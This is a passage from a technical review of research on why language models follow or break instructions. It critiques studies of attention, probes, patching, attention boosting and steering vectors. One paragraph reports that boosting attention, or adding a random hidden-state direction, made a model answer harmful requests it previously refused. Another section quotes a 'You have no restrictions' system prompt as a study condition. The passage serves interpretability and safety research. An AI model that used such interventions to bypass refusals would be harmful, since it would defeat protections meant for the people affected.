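Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, ranked the tokens instead. For each head, they took the smallest set of tokens T that together hold at least half of the attention, and calculated:

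score = (|T ∩ C| / |T|) / (|C| / N)

N is the number of tokens in the context. A score of 1 means that constraint tokens are as common among the most attended tokens as in the whole context. Qi and colleagues averaged this score over the heads in the last four layers.

Suppose a context has ten tokens, two of which state the constraint. One head gives the constraint tokens weights of 0.12 and 0.04, and gives the other eight 0.40, 0.10, 0.09, 0.08, 0.07, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. Li and colleagues' measure is (0.12 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.08. The top two tokens hold 0.52 of the attention, and one of them is a constraint token, so Qi and colleagues' score is (1/2) / (2/10) = 2.5. If the constraint weights were instead 0.09 and 0.07, Li and colleagues' measure would still be 0.08, but the top two tokens would be the ones with 0.40 and 0.10, so Qi and colleagues' score would drop to zero.

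The large weight of 0.40 is realistic, because many heads put much of their attention on the first token of the text, whatever it is. Researchers call this token an attention sink. If a sink receives more than half of a head's attention, T contains only that token, and the head scores zero no matter how it divides the rest.

### Less attention when reasoning hurts compliance

Li and colleagues tested whether models follow instructions better when they reason step by step before answering. They evaluated 15 models on IFEval and on ComplexBench, which has 1,150 prompts with several requirements that often depend on one another. Reasoning lowered compliance in 13 of 14 models on IFEval and in every model on ComplexBench. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's IFEval score, for example, fell from 75.2% to 59.0%.

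Researchers measured attention to the constraints in each prompt in two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Each model answered every prompt once directly and once after reasoning. Attention to the constraints was usually lower and varied less during the answers given after reasoning. On average, the drop was larger when reasoning turned a success into a failure than when it turned a failure into a success, especially in the early and middle layers. When reasoning helped, attention to the constraints often rose briefly around the answer.

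One would expect a general drop from the longer context. If attention were spread evenly, each token would get 1/100 of it in a context of 100 tokens and 1/400 after 300 more tokens of reasoning. The reasoning may also restate the requirement, and attention to that copy does not count, because C contains only tokens from the prompt.

The type of instruction might explain why the drop in attention was larger when reasoning hurt. Dilution explains this less easily, because Li and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between the length of the reasoning and its effect on compliance. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) switched the built-in reasoning of five Qwen3 models on and off, keeping the weights and task prompts the same. IFEval compliance fell by only 0.6 to 3.5 points, but 10% to 20% of prompts changed between pass and fail. Reasoning tended to help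 with requirements that involve counting or coordinating parts of the answer, such as a set number of words, and to hurt those that a single stray token can break, such as a ban on commas. Comparing prompts that reasoning helped with prompts it hurt therefore partly means comparing instruction types, whose wording may attract different amounts of attention regardless of reasoning's effect.

Some of the labels are also doubtful. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a haiku in Italian without commas, as the prompt required, but the answer counted as a failure because the reasoning contained commas. Senthil Kumar removed the reasoning before grading.

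### More attention when the task goes wrong

Qi and colleagues studied almost the reverse problem, whether requirements make a model worse at the task itself. They took problems that a model had already solved and ran it again with features of its correct answer added as requirements, such as the answer's length, keywords, style, method and structure. The model's first answer had already met these requirements, yet the model often failed on the second run. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct still solved 90.9% of the maths problems and 64.2% of the programming problems.

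Across seven models solving maths problems, failed runs had higher constraint attention scores than successful runs at most steps. Scores rose in both groups as the answer went on, but much more steeply in failed runs, so the gap was largest near the end. Qi and colleagues suggest that too much attention to the constraints may interfere with reasoning.

A failure here means a wrong or unacceptable solution, even if the answer complies perfectly. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to add up three people's crabs, avoid the word "metal", write at least 18 sentences and use clear headings. Its answer meets the other three requirements but gives the sum of 40, 36 and 46 as 86. In a separate test with keyword requirements, the models met more than 94% of the requirements on average but solved only 84% of the maths problems they had solved before.

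Not all the failures are due to the constraints. When Qi and colleagues added constraints to the maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 13.5% of those it had previously solved. When they only reworded the problems to make them as long as the constrained versions, it failed 7.3%. The effect of rewording was more than half as large as the effect of adding constraints, though they call it negligible.

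### Why the signs differ

Because a head's attention weights add up to 1, more weight on the constraint leaves less for the numbers in a maths problem. More attention to the constraint could therefore go with higher compliance but lower correctness, in which case both studies would be right. This remains a hypothesis, because neither study measured both outcomes in relation to attention.

Context length also affects the two formulas differently. Suppose a context grows from 100 tokens to 400, and a 20-token constraint's share of both the total attention and the most attended tokens falls from 20% to 10%. Li and colleagues' measure halves, because the average weight per constraint token falls from 0.010 to 0.005. But Qi and colleagues' score rises from 1 to 2, because the constraint's share of the context has fallen even more, from 20% to 5%.

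This could explain why the second score rises towards the end of an answer even in successful runs. If failed solutions also tended to be longer, the same effect would widen the gap between failures and successes. Comparing runs at the same context length would show how much of the gap remains.

Li and colleagues averaged over the whole answer and found the clearest contrast in the early and middle layers. Qi and colleagues examined only the last four layers and found the clearest contrast late in the answer. Both studies averaged over heads, which could hide a few heads that track the constraint closely. A better comparison would calculate both scores on the same answers, layer by layer, and grade each answer separately for compliance and correctness.

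### Which measures could serve as forecasts

Li and colleagues report a difference between group averages, although they describe lower constraint attention as "predictive of reasoning-induced failures". Measuring their attention drop requires two finished answers, and by then a program could check the answers directly. The gap that Qi and colleagues found is also of little use for prediction, because it is widest when the answer is almost complete.

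The first point of either trace is more promising because it uses the attention weights at the last position of the prompt, which exist before any output. Neither study tested whether these weights predict compliance. A test would have to compare prompts of the same instruction type, for the same reason as with probes, and control for instruction length and prompt length. An average over the first 50 tokens of an answer would come too late to forecast compliance from the prompt, but it could still be used to stop a long answer that is likely to fail.

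A predictor based on attention would also have to beat one based on the text alone. For each model, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict whether reasoning would improve that model's compliance. These copies had no access to the model's attention, and their validation accuracy was typically between 75% and 92%. Using their predictions to switch reasoning on or off raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on IFEval from 59.0% to 69.7%. This is below the 75.2% it scored without ever reasoning, but the two figures come from different sets of prompts because half of the prompts were used for training.

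Some evidence suggests that how a model processes the prompt influences which answers fail. Senthil Kumar studied requirements that a Qwen3 model met in one reasoning mode but broke in the other. He copied the output of one layer's attention or MLP part, at all prompt positions, from the successful run into the failing one. Of the failures on exact-form requirements, 52% were repaired by at least one such patch, compared with 31% of those on counting and coordination. But attention patches worked about as often as MLP patches, so attention had no special role. Some patches may also have worked by moving the model partly into the other reasoning mode, without changing how it represents the requirement.

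### What attention weights leave out

An attention weight shows how much a head could take from a token, but what it actually takes also depends on that token's value vector, which holds the information the head passes on. The head's output is:

output = Σ a_j × v_j

A token with an attention weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.06 to the head's output. A token with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 2 contributes a vector of length 0.2, which is more than three times as long. Attention sinks are an extreme case because they receive large weights but carry little information. Later parts of the network may then cancel the head's output or not use it.

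Information about the requirement can also reach the answer indirectly. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) distinguishes a direct path, where the model attends to the prompt, from a relay path, where it attends to later tokens that already carry information from the prompt. Xiang ran models on two different prompts followed by the same human-written text, so any difference in the hidden states had to come from the prompts. In the trained models, which included the 160-million-parameter Pythia, the difference shrank roughly as t^(−0.55) to t^(−0.7), where t is the number of tokens since the prompt. At t^(−0.6), the difference falls by about three-quarters each time t increases tenfold. Xiang concludes that attention weights alone are a misleading proxy for this flow of information.

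A low attention weight on the constraint may mean that the model has lost track of it, or that the information is already elsewhere. A high weight doesn't guarantee compliance. Senthil Kumar used a model trained to rank search results to score how relevant each reasoning text was to the requirement. For counting and coordination requirements, the correlation between relevance and compliance was only about 0.02. Average relevance was highest in the 39 cases where reasoning turned a success into a failure, so in those cases the model had written about the rule before breaking it.

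### Raising attention to the instruction

Researchers can test whether attention affects compliance by changing it. Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, set a target for the instruction's share of attention, ψ_target, usually 10%. Whenever the current share ψ is lower, their method, SpotLight, adds a bias to the instruction tokens' scores before the softmax:

bias = log(ψ_target / ψ)

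When the instruction's current share of attention is 5%, the bias is log 2, which doubles the instruction's weight before normalisation. The new share is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.95), or about 9.5%. The method applies a bias in every layer to each head whose share is below the target. The table gives the percentage of IFEval prompts on which each model met every requirement. PASTA, an older method, selects a set of heads and reduces their attention to everything except the instruction.

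| Model | Unchanged | PASTA | SpotLight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 42 | 42 | 53 |
| Mistral 7B | 35 | 32 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47 | 50 | 54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42 | 44 | 51 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 41 | 42 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45 | 45 | 54 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 49 | 52 | 55 |

SpotLight raised compliance in all seven models, by about 8 points on average, but the scores without it are strangely low. In this study, Qwen2.5 72B met 61% of individual requirements without SpotLight and 67% with it, while Qi and colleagues report 90.8% for the same model on IFEval. Venkateswaran and Contractor had another language model rewrite the prompts to separate the instructions from the tasks, which may have made some requirements harder to follow. If so, part of the gain could come from SpotLight offsetting that added difficulty.

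Their other tests suggest that compliance depends on more than the instruction's share of attention. Rescaling the attention weights after the softmax can produce a similar share, but it worked less well, and compliance fell sharply at higher targets. In Llama 3.1 8B, changing only one head, or all the heads in one layer, had erratic effects and often reduced compliance.

Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, used a simpler method, InstABoost, which multiplies the instruction's weight before normalisation by a constant M:

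new share = Mψ / (Mψ + 1 − ψ)

If the instruction starts with 5% of the attention, M = 3 raises its share to about 14% and M = 19 raises it to 50%. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the boost increased the success rate for expressing a requested emotion from 69% to 88%, and for adopting a requested persona from 86% to 92.5%. It made no difference on general question answering and no clear difference on avoiding toxic text.

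The largest gain was for an instruction meant to make the model answer harmful requests, where success rose from 0% to 59%. But adding a random direction to the hidden states gave 83% success, so breaking a model's refusals is weak evidence that attention to the instruction matters.

Too much attention to the instruction can harm the rest of the answer. Guardieiro and colleagues told a model to sound sad and asked it to define art. With SpotLight's target set to 40%, the model wrote about being sad and ignored the question. With InstABoost, the answer stayed relevant even at M = 19. Xiang found that a mild boost made models follow instructions more often but also repeat the instruction in the answer. These results fit the idea that the constraint and the task compete for attention, which the failures Qi and colleagues observed might also suggest.

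The experiments are fairly good evidence that raising attention to an instruction can improve compliance. They don't show that low attention caused the original failures, since a boost could also help a model that had broken the rule for another reason. Researchers could check this with SpotLight, which calculates the instruction's share of attention before changing it. If low attention is the cause, the boost should mostly fix answers where that share was lowest, and boosting the same number of other prompt tokens should fix far fewer answers.

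## Instructions that are represented but not acted on

A model can break an instruction that its hidden states clearly contain. Following can fail in at least three places:

- The instruction is not encoded, so the information never reaches the states from which the model computes its answer.
- The instruction is encoded but not used, because later layers ignore it.
- The instruction is used but outweighed, because something else pushes the answer harder in another direction.

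Three studies from 2026 argue that models can represent a requirement without acting on it, but none cleanly shows a model ignoring an instruction it had encoded. The best evidence is for a habit overriding an instruction.

### Reading a requirement from the prompt

Most frontier models have answered "walk" when asked whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, although the car has to be there. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) used 100 scenarios of this kind, where an obvious cue suggests one answer and an unstated requirement rules it out. Each scenario also has a version without the requirement. The researchers trained linear probes on the states of Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B at the end of the prompt to tell the two versions apart. On scenarios left out of training, probes at the best layer were 94.5% accurate for Qwen and 88.0% for GPT-OSS,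 compared with 50% for guessing.

Removing a requirement means rewriting the scenario, so these probes may detect wording shared by the rewritten versions instead of the requirement itself. A classifier that used only the text would show how much this matters, but the paper doesn't report one.

The gap between what the states contain and what the model does is small for GPT-OSS-20B. The model answered correctly 76.5% of the time with the requirement and 86.8% without it, an average of about 82%. The probe's accuracy was 88.0%, only 6 points higher, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points across test sets. The gap is clearer for Qwen3-14B, which answered correctly about 76% of the time both with and without the requirement.

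For *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) wrote 20 system prompts, the instructions a developer places before the user's message, with four in each of five categories: minimal, persona, safety, format and subject area. At each layer, they subtracted the hidden state without a system prompt from the state with one, then trained a linear probe to identify the category from the difference. Across 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, accuracy averaged 97.8% and never fell below 85%, compared with a chance level of 21%.

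However, the 1,900 examples came from only 19 prompts, each combined with the same 100 queries. The paper doesn't mention keeping any prompt out of training, so the probe may have learned to recognise the 19 wordings rather than the five categories. In both studies, the labels describe the prompt rather than the model's answer, so even a perfect probe of this kind would not predict whether the model complies.

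### Testing whether the model uses it

Li and colleagues tested whether the encoded requirement affects the answer by comparing probe scores with how strongly the model favoured the right answer over the wrong one. At the probes' best layers, the rank correlation was 0.125 for Qwen3-14B and 0.224 for GPT-OSS-20B, both below the 0.30 minimum they had set for saying that the model uses the information. The highest correlations at any layer were 0.242 and 0.302. They describe both as below the minimum, although 0.302 is slightly above it.

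A weak correlation is poor evidence that a model ignores the requirement. Suppose the probe scores two prompts with the requirement at 3 and 2, and two without it at −2 and −3. A model that uses the requirement well will favour the right answer on all four, perhaps by 5, 4, 4 and 5. The correlation between the probe's scores and these margins is then zero. The paper doesn't say whether it pooled the two versions. If it used only prompts with the requirement, the correlation would still be hard to interpret, because the probe was trained to give all of those a high score.

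Activation patching is a more direct test. The researchers took the model's internal state at the end of a prompt that states the requirement outright and inserted it into a run on the version that leaves the requirement implicit. In Qwen3-14B, the average gap in log-probability between the right and wrong answers rose from 1.40 to 7.78, which means the right answer went from about 4 times as probable as the wrong one to about 2,400 times. In GPT-OSS-20B, the gap hardly changed, from 0.49 to 0.42. The paper concludes that both models encode the requirement but that GPT-OSS does not use it when choosing an answer.

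The experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion. The patch replaced the entire hidden state, including any answer the model had begun to form, so the repair in Qwen doesn't show that the probe's direction had an effect. The patch also halved Qwen's average margin on the versions without the requirement, from 1.66 to 0.82, though the paper calls this margin "essentially unchanged".

GPT-OSS-20B normally reasons before it answers, so the probabilities at the end of the prompt may reveal little about its eventual decision. Before any patch, they were nearly equal for the two answers. The researchers acknowledge that patching several layers might have worked where patching one did not. They also mention a control that uses states from other scenarios, but report no result for it.

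When the prompt stated the requirement outright, both models answered correctly about 94% of the time. Most of the failures involve requirements the user leaves unstated, so they may have little to do with why models break explicit instructions.

The study's paired prompts also show that a model can give the right answer without using the requirement. Seven of the 14 models tested did noticeably worse when the requirement was absent. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was right 88.6% of the time with it and 60.4% without it, because it often gave the cautious answer either way. A model can also comply with an instruction by accident. If it always writes short answers, it will pass every test that asks for fewer than 100 words, even if it doesn't use the instruction. An ordinary grader would miss this because it checks only the answer, but running the prompt again without the instruction would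 reveal it.

Li and colleagues also tried four prompting strategies on ten models, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning or a list of preconditions. Accuracy rose by an average of only 1 to 4 points when the requirement applied and fell by 42 to 48 points when it did not. They attribute this to the models mentioning the requirement and then acting on it, whether or not it applied.

The fall is suspiciously large. In a related test of built-in reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4% or less on the versions without the requirement. The paper also lists one accuracy as −0.02, which is impossible. An error in the grading or the calculations could explain some of these results.

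### What a change in geometry measures

Usama and Chang argue that models read safety prompts but do not deeply act on them. Their main evidence is a similarity measure called *centered kernel alignment* (CKA). Let X be a table of hidden states at one layer without a system prompt, with one row per token and one column for each number in the state. Y is the matching table for the same tokens with a system prompt. After subtracting the average of each column, they calculate:

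CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In effect, CKA measures how similar each token is to every other token under each condition, then compares the two patterns of similarity. It is 1 if the patterns differ only in scale and 0 if they are uncorrelated.

Usama and Chang counted a layer as changed when its average CKA fell below 0.95. Persona prompts changed 50.3% of layers on average, format prompts 44.5%, and subject-area prompts 26.2%. Safety prompts changed only 7.3%, not significantly more than the 4.9% for minimal prompts such as "You are an AI." Persona prompts also changed more layers than safety prompts in larger models, with 81.5% versus 9.1% in Llama-3.1-70B and 33.0% versus 5.1% in Qwen-2.5-72B.

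A change to a model's hidden states can have a large effect on behaviour while hardly affecting centered kernel alignment (CKA). Adding the same vector to every token's hidden state leaves CKA at exactly 1, because CKA subtracts the average hidden state before comparing. Steering often makes this kind of change. A safety prompt that worked by shifting all the states in one direction would also hardly affect CKA, though a probe could easily detect the shift at every layer.

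A bigger problem is that the low figure for safety prompts may show only that the instruction did not apply to the queries. Usama and Chang used 100 general requests, such as factual questions and creative tasks. One safety prompt tells the model to refuse requests involving violence, hacking or illegal activities, so a model that obeys it perfectly should answer an ordinary factual question as it would without the prompt. A persona prompt such as "You are a Shakespearean actor", by contrast, affects every answer.

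The prompt "You have no restrictions" produced a pattern of CKA across layers that had an average correlation of 0.997 with that of the restrictive safety prompts. This comparison is also less informative because there was little for either kind of prompt to change in the model's responses to these queries. Even on harmful requests, similar CKA patterns would show only that the prompts changed similar layers, possibly moving the states in opposite directions.

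Neither of the paper's two links between geometry and behaviour measures whether models obeyed the safety prompts. One uses ROUGE-L, which measures how much two texts share the same words in the same order. Across 17 models, those with more changed layers tended to give more varied answers under the 20 prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.761. A model's answers could vary widely between prompts even if it disobeyed most of them.

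The other link is a patching test on ten coding questions. Usama and Chang took states from a run without the system prompt and substituted them at either the five layers the system prompt changed most or the five it changed least. They measured how much this altered the share of output lines that looked like code. Patching the most changed layers had the larger effect in 16 of 17 models. The design nearly guarantees this result, since replacing a state with a nearly identical one should do very little. A test of safety prompts would need harmful requests and a grader that checks for refusals.

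### Instructions outweighed by habit

It is simpler to see whether a model follows an instruction when the model controls a robot, because an observer can check which object the robot picks up. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied world action models, which predict both video and robot movements from camera images and a written instruction. These models often repeat the action they learned for a scene even when the instruction asks for something else.

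Researchers trained linear probes at 270 places in the model OpenWAM to distinguish image patches showing the instructed object from patches showing other candidate objects. The probes' average accuracy was 51.5%, close to chance. It was 77.5% in a version of the model further trained on scenes where different instructions required different actions.

They then tested whether probe scores predicted success on 36 instructions in 15 new scenes. They ran each instruction 20 times on both the original model and a version that had received less of the extra training than the one above. The original succeeded 7.2% of the time and the trained version 44.9%. After they adjusted for the difference between the models, a probe score one standard deviation higher was associated with 2.96 times the odds of success, for example a 66% chance instead of 40%.

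The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to about 8.6 and a p-value of 0.045. Within each model, the rank correlation between probe score and success was about 0.32 or 0.33 and not statistically significant. Without the adjustment for the model, the link looked much stronger, with odds 4.16 times as high. But about half the variance in the probe scores comes from the gap between the two models, and pooling models can inflate the result just as pooling instruction types can.

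Attention did not predict success any better. Across the 24 instructions suitable for this analysis, the share of attention on words that distinguished one instruction from another had a correlation of −0.01 with success, though the confidence interval (−0.25 to 0.21) is too wide to rule out a modest link. Training that improved instruction-following affected attention to these words inconsistently. Attention fell by about 21% after the longer course of training, hardly changed after the shorter one, and rose by about 17% with a different training method. All three made attention more selective, so that patches showing the instructed object attended more to the distinguishing words than other objects' patches did. But selectivity did not predict success on individual instructions either.

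Ji and colleagues explain the original model's failures as a competition between the instruction and a habit. Suppose a scene contains objects A and B, and the model habitually picks B. The hidden state for A minus the hidden state for B has two parts:

difference when told to pick A = U + I

difference when told to pick B = U − I

I is the part that changes with the instruction. U stays the same and includes the habit and the objects' appearance. Running the model on the same image once with each instruction gives the two differences. U is half their sum, and I is half the result of subtracting the second from the first.

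Suppose a later layer reads these differences along a direction w and picks A when the result is positive. If w·U is −5 and w·I is 2, the result is −3 when the instruction names A and −7 when it names B. The robot picks B both times, even though the instruction changed the signal. If w·I rises to 6, the results become 1 and −11, and the robot follows both instructions. A linear probe that has to recognise the target under both instructions has the same problem, so it can score near chance even when the instruction has changed the signal.

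At one layer of OpenWAM, the average length of I was 3.4 and that of U was 26.1. Ji and colleagues then trained the model so that the instructed object was easier to read linearly from its states. The average length of I rose to 14.1, and that of U fell to 22.9. On a benchmark that changes the instructions for familiar scenes, success rose from 5.1% to 65.1%. This is good evidence that strengthening the signal helps, although the training also supplied labels showing which object each instruction meant.

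In two further experiments on picking up objects, the researchers changed the hidden states without retraining the model. Adding 32 times I to the states for the instructed object raised success from 3.8% to 53.0%, and moving the habit's signal towards that object raised it to 50.8%. Later layers can evidently respond to both kinds of signal. But by choosing which image patches to change, the researchers also gave the model the target's location. At the lengths given above, 32 times I is also about four times as long as U and far stronger than the signal the model produces itself. The experiments therefore support the competition account but don't show that it explains most ordinary failures.

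Rana's forbidden words may be a similar case in text, where the most natural answer sometimes outweighs the prohibition.

### Which probe could detect each failure

A probe for the instruction's content, such as which keyword the user requires, can help tell these failures apart, but only alongside other tests.

| Where following fails | Result from a content probe | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
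| Not encoded | Close to guessing where the model computes its answer | More flexible probes also fail |
| Encoded but not used | Accurate in both successes and failures | Changing the encoded information leaves the answer the same |
| Used but outweighed | Often accurate, but may be weak | A competing signal is stronger in failures |

The position of the probe matters most for the first kind of failure. The states at the instruction's words almost always encode something about the instruction, so a researcher would need to probe the positions from which the model writes its answer. Even there, a linear probe can fail when the information is present. OpenWAM's probes performed near chance, yet the model's states contained a component that changed with the instruction.

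Detecting the second kind takes a causal test, such as steering, as well as a probe.

For the third kind, a researcher needs to measure both the instruction signal and the signal competing with it. Suppose two prompts each have an instruction signal of 2, but the competing signal is 1 in the first and 5 in the second. The model would probably follow the instruction in the first prompt but not in the second. A probe that reads only the instruction signal would give both prompts the same score, while one that also subtracts the competing signal would rank them correctly.

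A compliance probe trained on graded answers could learn this subtraction by giving positive weights to the instruction and negative weights to its competitor. It might then fail on new instruction types because their competitors are different. For example, the tendency to use a forbidden word may lie along a different direction from the tendency to add a friendly remark after a required closing sentence. This could help explain why Heo and colleagues' probes did not transfer, though nobody appears to have tested it.

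## What steering along these directions shows

A probe's forecast leaves open whether the signal it reads affects the answer. Steering tests this by adding a multiple of a direction D to the hidden state:

h′ = h + αD

The number α sets how strongly steering pushes the model's internal state along a direction, and a negative α pushes it the opposite way. Steering has raised compliance in several open models, though often by only a few percentage points when the prompt already states the instruction. The direction that best predicts compliance often works poorly for steering, and even when steering succeeds, the mechanism can remain unclear.

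### Two sources of directions

Heo and colleagues used their probe's weights as D. These weights separate prompts the model followed from prompts it did not, and all the prompts contain an instruction.

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, compared prompts with and without an instruction. For example, they recorded the prompt-final state for "List some facts about Lionel Messi" and for the same request with a demand for valid JSON, then subtracted the first from the second. They averaged such differences over many requests and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction, D. It reflects whether the prompt contains the instruction, regardless of whether the model follows it.

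Even with identical labels, a probe and a mean difference can point in different directions. The mean difference, Δμ, joins the centres of the two groups of states. A probe also takes account of how states vary within each group. Fisher's discriminant, a probe with a simple formula, makes this explicit:

w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number in the state varies within a group and how the numbers vary together.

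Suppose a state has only two numbers, x and y. Successes average one unit higher than failures on x, and the two groups have the same average y. Within each group, both numbers have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The mean difference is (1, 0), but the discriminant is proportional to (1, −0.8), because subtracting some of y cancels part of the noise in x. If the values follow normal distributions, ranking by x alone gives an AUROC of 0.76, and ranking by the discriminant raises it to 0.88. But steering along the discriminant also lowers y, even though successes and failures don't differ in their average y.

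Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested how much this matters in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They studied truthfulness and sentiment, not compliance. They built a range of directions between the discriminant and the mean difference:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

I is the identity matrix, and a larger λ moves the direction towards the mean difference. They set the strength so that every direction changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. The same was true in 59 of 60 combinations when they also varied the layer. They calculated their directions with a formula, so a trained probe like Heo and colleagues' may behave somewhat differently.

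The success of steering also depends on which internal states the direction is computed from. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, steered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to mention a topic, adopt a style, refuse or write nonsense. Steering succeeded 48% of the time on average with directions from the state at the end of the prompt, compared with 20% for directions averaged over answers that already showed the behaviour. A probe at the end of an answer might therefore detect compliance well but supply a poor direction for steering.

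### Steering along the probe's weights

Heo and colleagues steered the four models they had probed. The table gives the percentage of IFEval-simple prompts each model followed. The last column gives the gain as a number of prompts, out of about 500.

| Model | No steering | Random direction | Probe direction | Net gain in prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 57 | 55 | 59 | 10 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 61 | 54 | 65 | 20 |
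| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 58 | 56 | 64 | 30 |
| Phi-3-mini | 71 | 63 | 74 | 15 |

These gains are small compared with the sampling error. If steering fixed 30 of the 7-billion-parameter Llama model's answers and broke 20 others, the net gain of 10 would have a standard error of about 7, so chance could easily produce it. Mistral's gain of 30 is harder to explain by chance. The paper's standard deviations, at most 0.02 for the probe direction, measure variation between three random seeds and don't include the uncertainty from the choice of prompts.

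The researchers also trained the probe on all the prompts they later used for steering. In a footnote, they report that training on 70% of the data and steering on the other 30% gave results that were "similar but slightly worse", but they give no figures. Because the gain was two points, a slightly worse result could mean no gain. They tuned α for each model and instruction type on a tenth of the data, but they list only one value per model, between 0.1 and 0.3.

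Steering along the probe direction beat steering along random directions by a wider margin, 4 to 11 points, but much of that gap comes from random directions lowering compliance in every model. If the random directions used the strengths tuned for the probe, the comparison also favored the probe, since a strength near zero would have left compliance unchanged.

Heo and colleagues' edit could improve compliance without improving how the model processes the instruction. They changed the state at the final prompt token in the last layer, where results depended less on α, and no later layer uses that state. If they edited only that position, as their description implies, the edit could directly change only the first token of the answer, and any missing keyword would appear only because the answer began differently. If they also edited the states during the answer, the same vector would favour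 roughly the same words at every step.

Steering did not reduce quality as measured by the share of compliant answers that GPT-4 scored above 7 on a scale from 0 to 9. That share stayed at 87% for the smaller Llama model and rose by 2 or 3 percentage points for the others. The measure excludes answers that broke the instruction, so it would not detect any loss of quality in them.

### Adding the instruction as a vector

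Stolfo and colleagues steered Phi-3 Mini, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Mistral 7B at one layer, but at every token position. For format instructions, they calculated the strength afresh each time:

α = z̄ − h·D

Here z̄ is the average of h·D on prompts that contain the instruction. If z̄ is 8 and h·D is 3 for the current state, the method adds 5 units of D, and if h·D is already 8, it adds nothing.

The researchers tested 163 prompts with instructions about format, such as using only lower case or wrapping the answer in quotation marks. When they left the instruction out, the models complied by chance about 10% of the time. Adding the vector raised this to about 30%. With the instruction in the prompt and no steering, compliance was between 60% and 90%, so the vector raised compliance by roughly a quarter to two-fifths as much as the written instruction did. Using both together notably improved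 compliance in only two of the four models. The formula helps explain why. When the prompt contains the instruction, the prompt-final state already has about the right value on average, so most of the correction has to come later, if the value drifts as the model writes.

The vector also loses details that differ between prompts. It worked poorly when the instruction was to end the response with a given sentence, because the vector averages over many different sentences.

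Length is easier to control. Increasing the strength of a vector built from requests to be brief shortened Phi-3's plot for a film from 324 words to 81 and then to 23. The vector also improved compliance with limits of one to five sentences, but a model can meet a maximum just by writing less, without counting sentences more accurately.

For required words, the researchers made a separate vector for each word from 20 examples, and steering made the words appear more often. For forbidden words, the vector for "do not use this word" carried the instruction's content but raised the forbidden word's score, so adding it would have encouraged the violation. The researchers instead subtracted the vector for including the word, which worked. In one case, Phi-3 wrote "steps" in a guide despite an instruction to avoid "step", and steering removed it.

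Vectors from the instruction-tuned Gemma models also improved compliance in the corresponding base models. In the 2B base model, they worked better than its own vectors. Instruction tuning seems to preserve enough of the geometry of a model's representations for a vector from the tuned version to work in the base version.

To measure quality, the researchers had GPT-4o write five yes-or-no questions about each request and check the model's responses against them. Steering usually lowered the quality score slightly, by about as much as putting the instruction in the prompt did. In a few cases, the steered model repeated itself or wrote nonsense.

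### Features that detect and features that act

A *sparse autoencoder* offers another source of directions. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few items in a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + Σ a_j d_j

Each d_j is a direction, called a feature, and a_j measures how active that feature is. For any given state, most of the a_j are zero. Researchers can look up which texts activate a feature, or add its direction to the state to steer the model.

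In *SAIF*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for features that became active when they added an instruction to a text. They wrote each instruction in six ways, in several languages, to avoid picking features tied to one wording. They then added the 15 most responsive features to the last layer of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each at its average activation.

When steered to translate into French, Gemma-2-2B complied fully about a quarter of the time. The "loose" accuracy reached about 70%, but it also counts answers that show an understanding of the instruction without carrying it out, whereas IFEval's loose check only allows for differences in formatting. One loose success is a garbled English passage containing the words "French translation". Features that make words about French more likely could produce such an answer without making the model translate.

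Steering with a single feature gave zero accuracy, even when that feature responded strongly to talk of translation. Accuracy stayed near zero with fewer than five features, peaked at 15 and then declined. He et al. conclude that an instruction consists of several concepts. That may be right, but adding more features at their usual strengths also makes the total change larger. Comparing different numbers of features while keeping the size of the total change fixed would separate the two explanations.

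A feature that detects translation does not necessarily cause the model to translate. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish *input features*, which respond to particular tokens in the text, from *output features*, which make particular tokens more likely. They studied Gemma-2 2B and 9B. They scored each feature's effect on the output by amplifying the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measuring how much this promoted the words that the logit lens associates with the feature.

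One feature in layer 8 responds to "primary" in the input. Amplifying it moderately barely changed the text, and amplifying it strongly made the model write "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 rarely responds to "hair" in the input, but amplifying it made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Features that mainly respond to the input, like the first, were common in the first half of the network, and features that mainly affect the output, like the second, were common in the last third. Few features scored highly on both measures.

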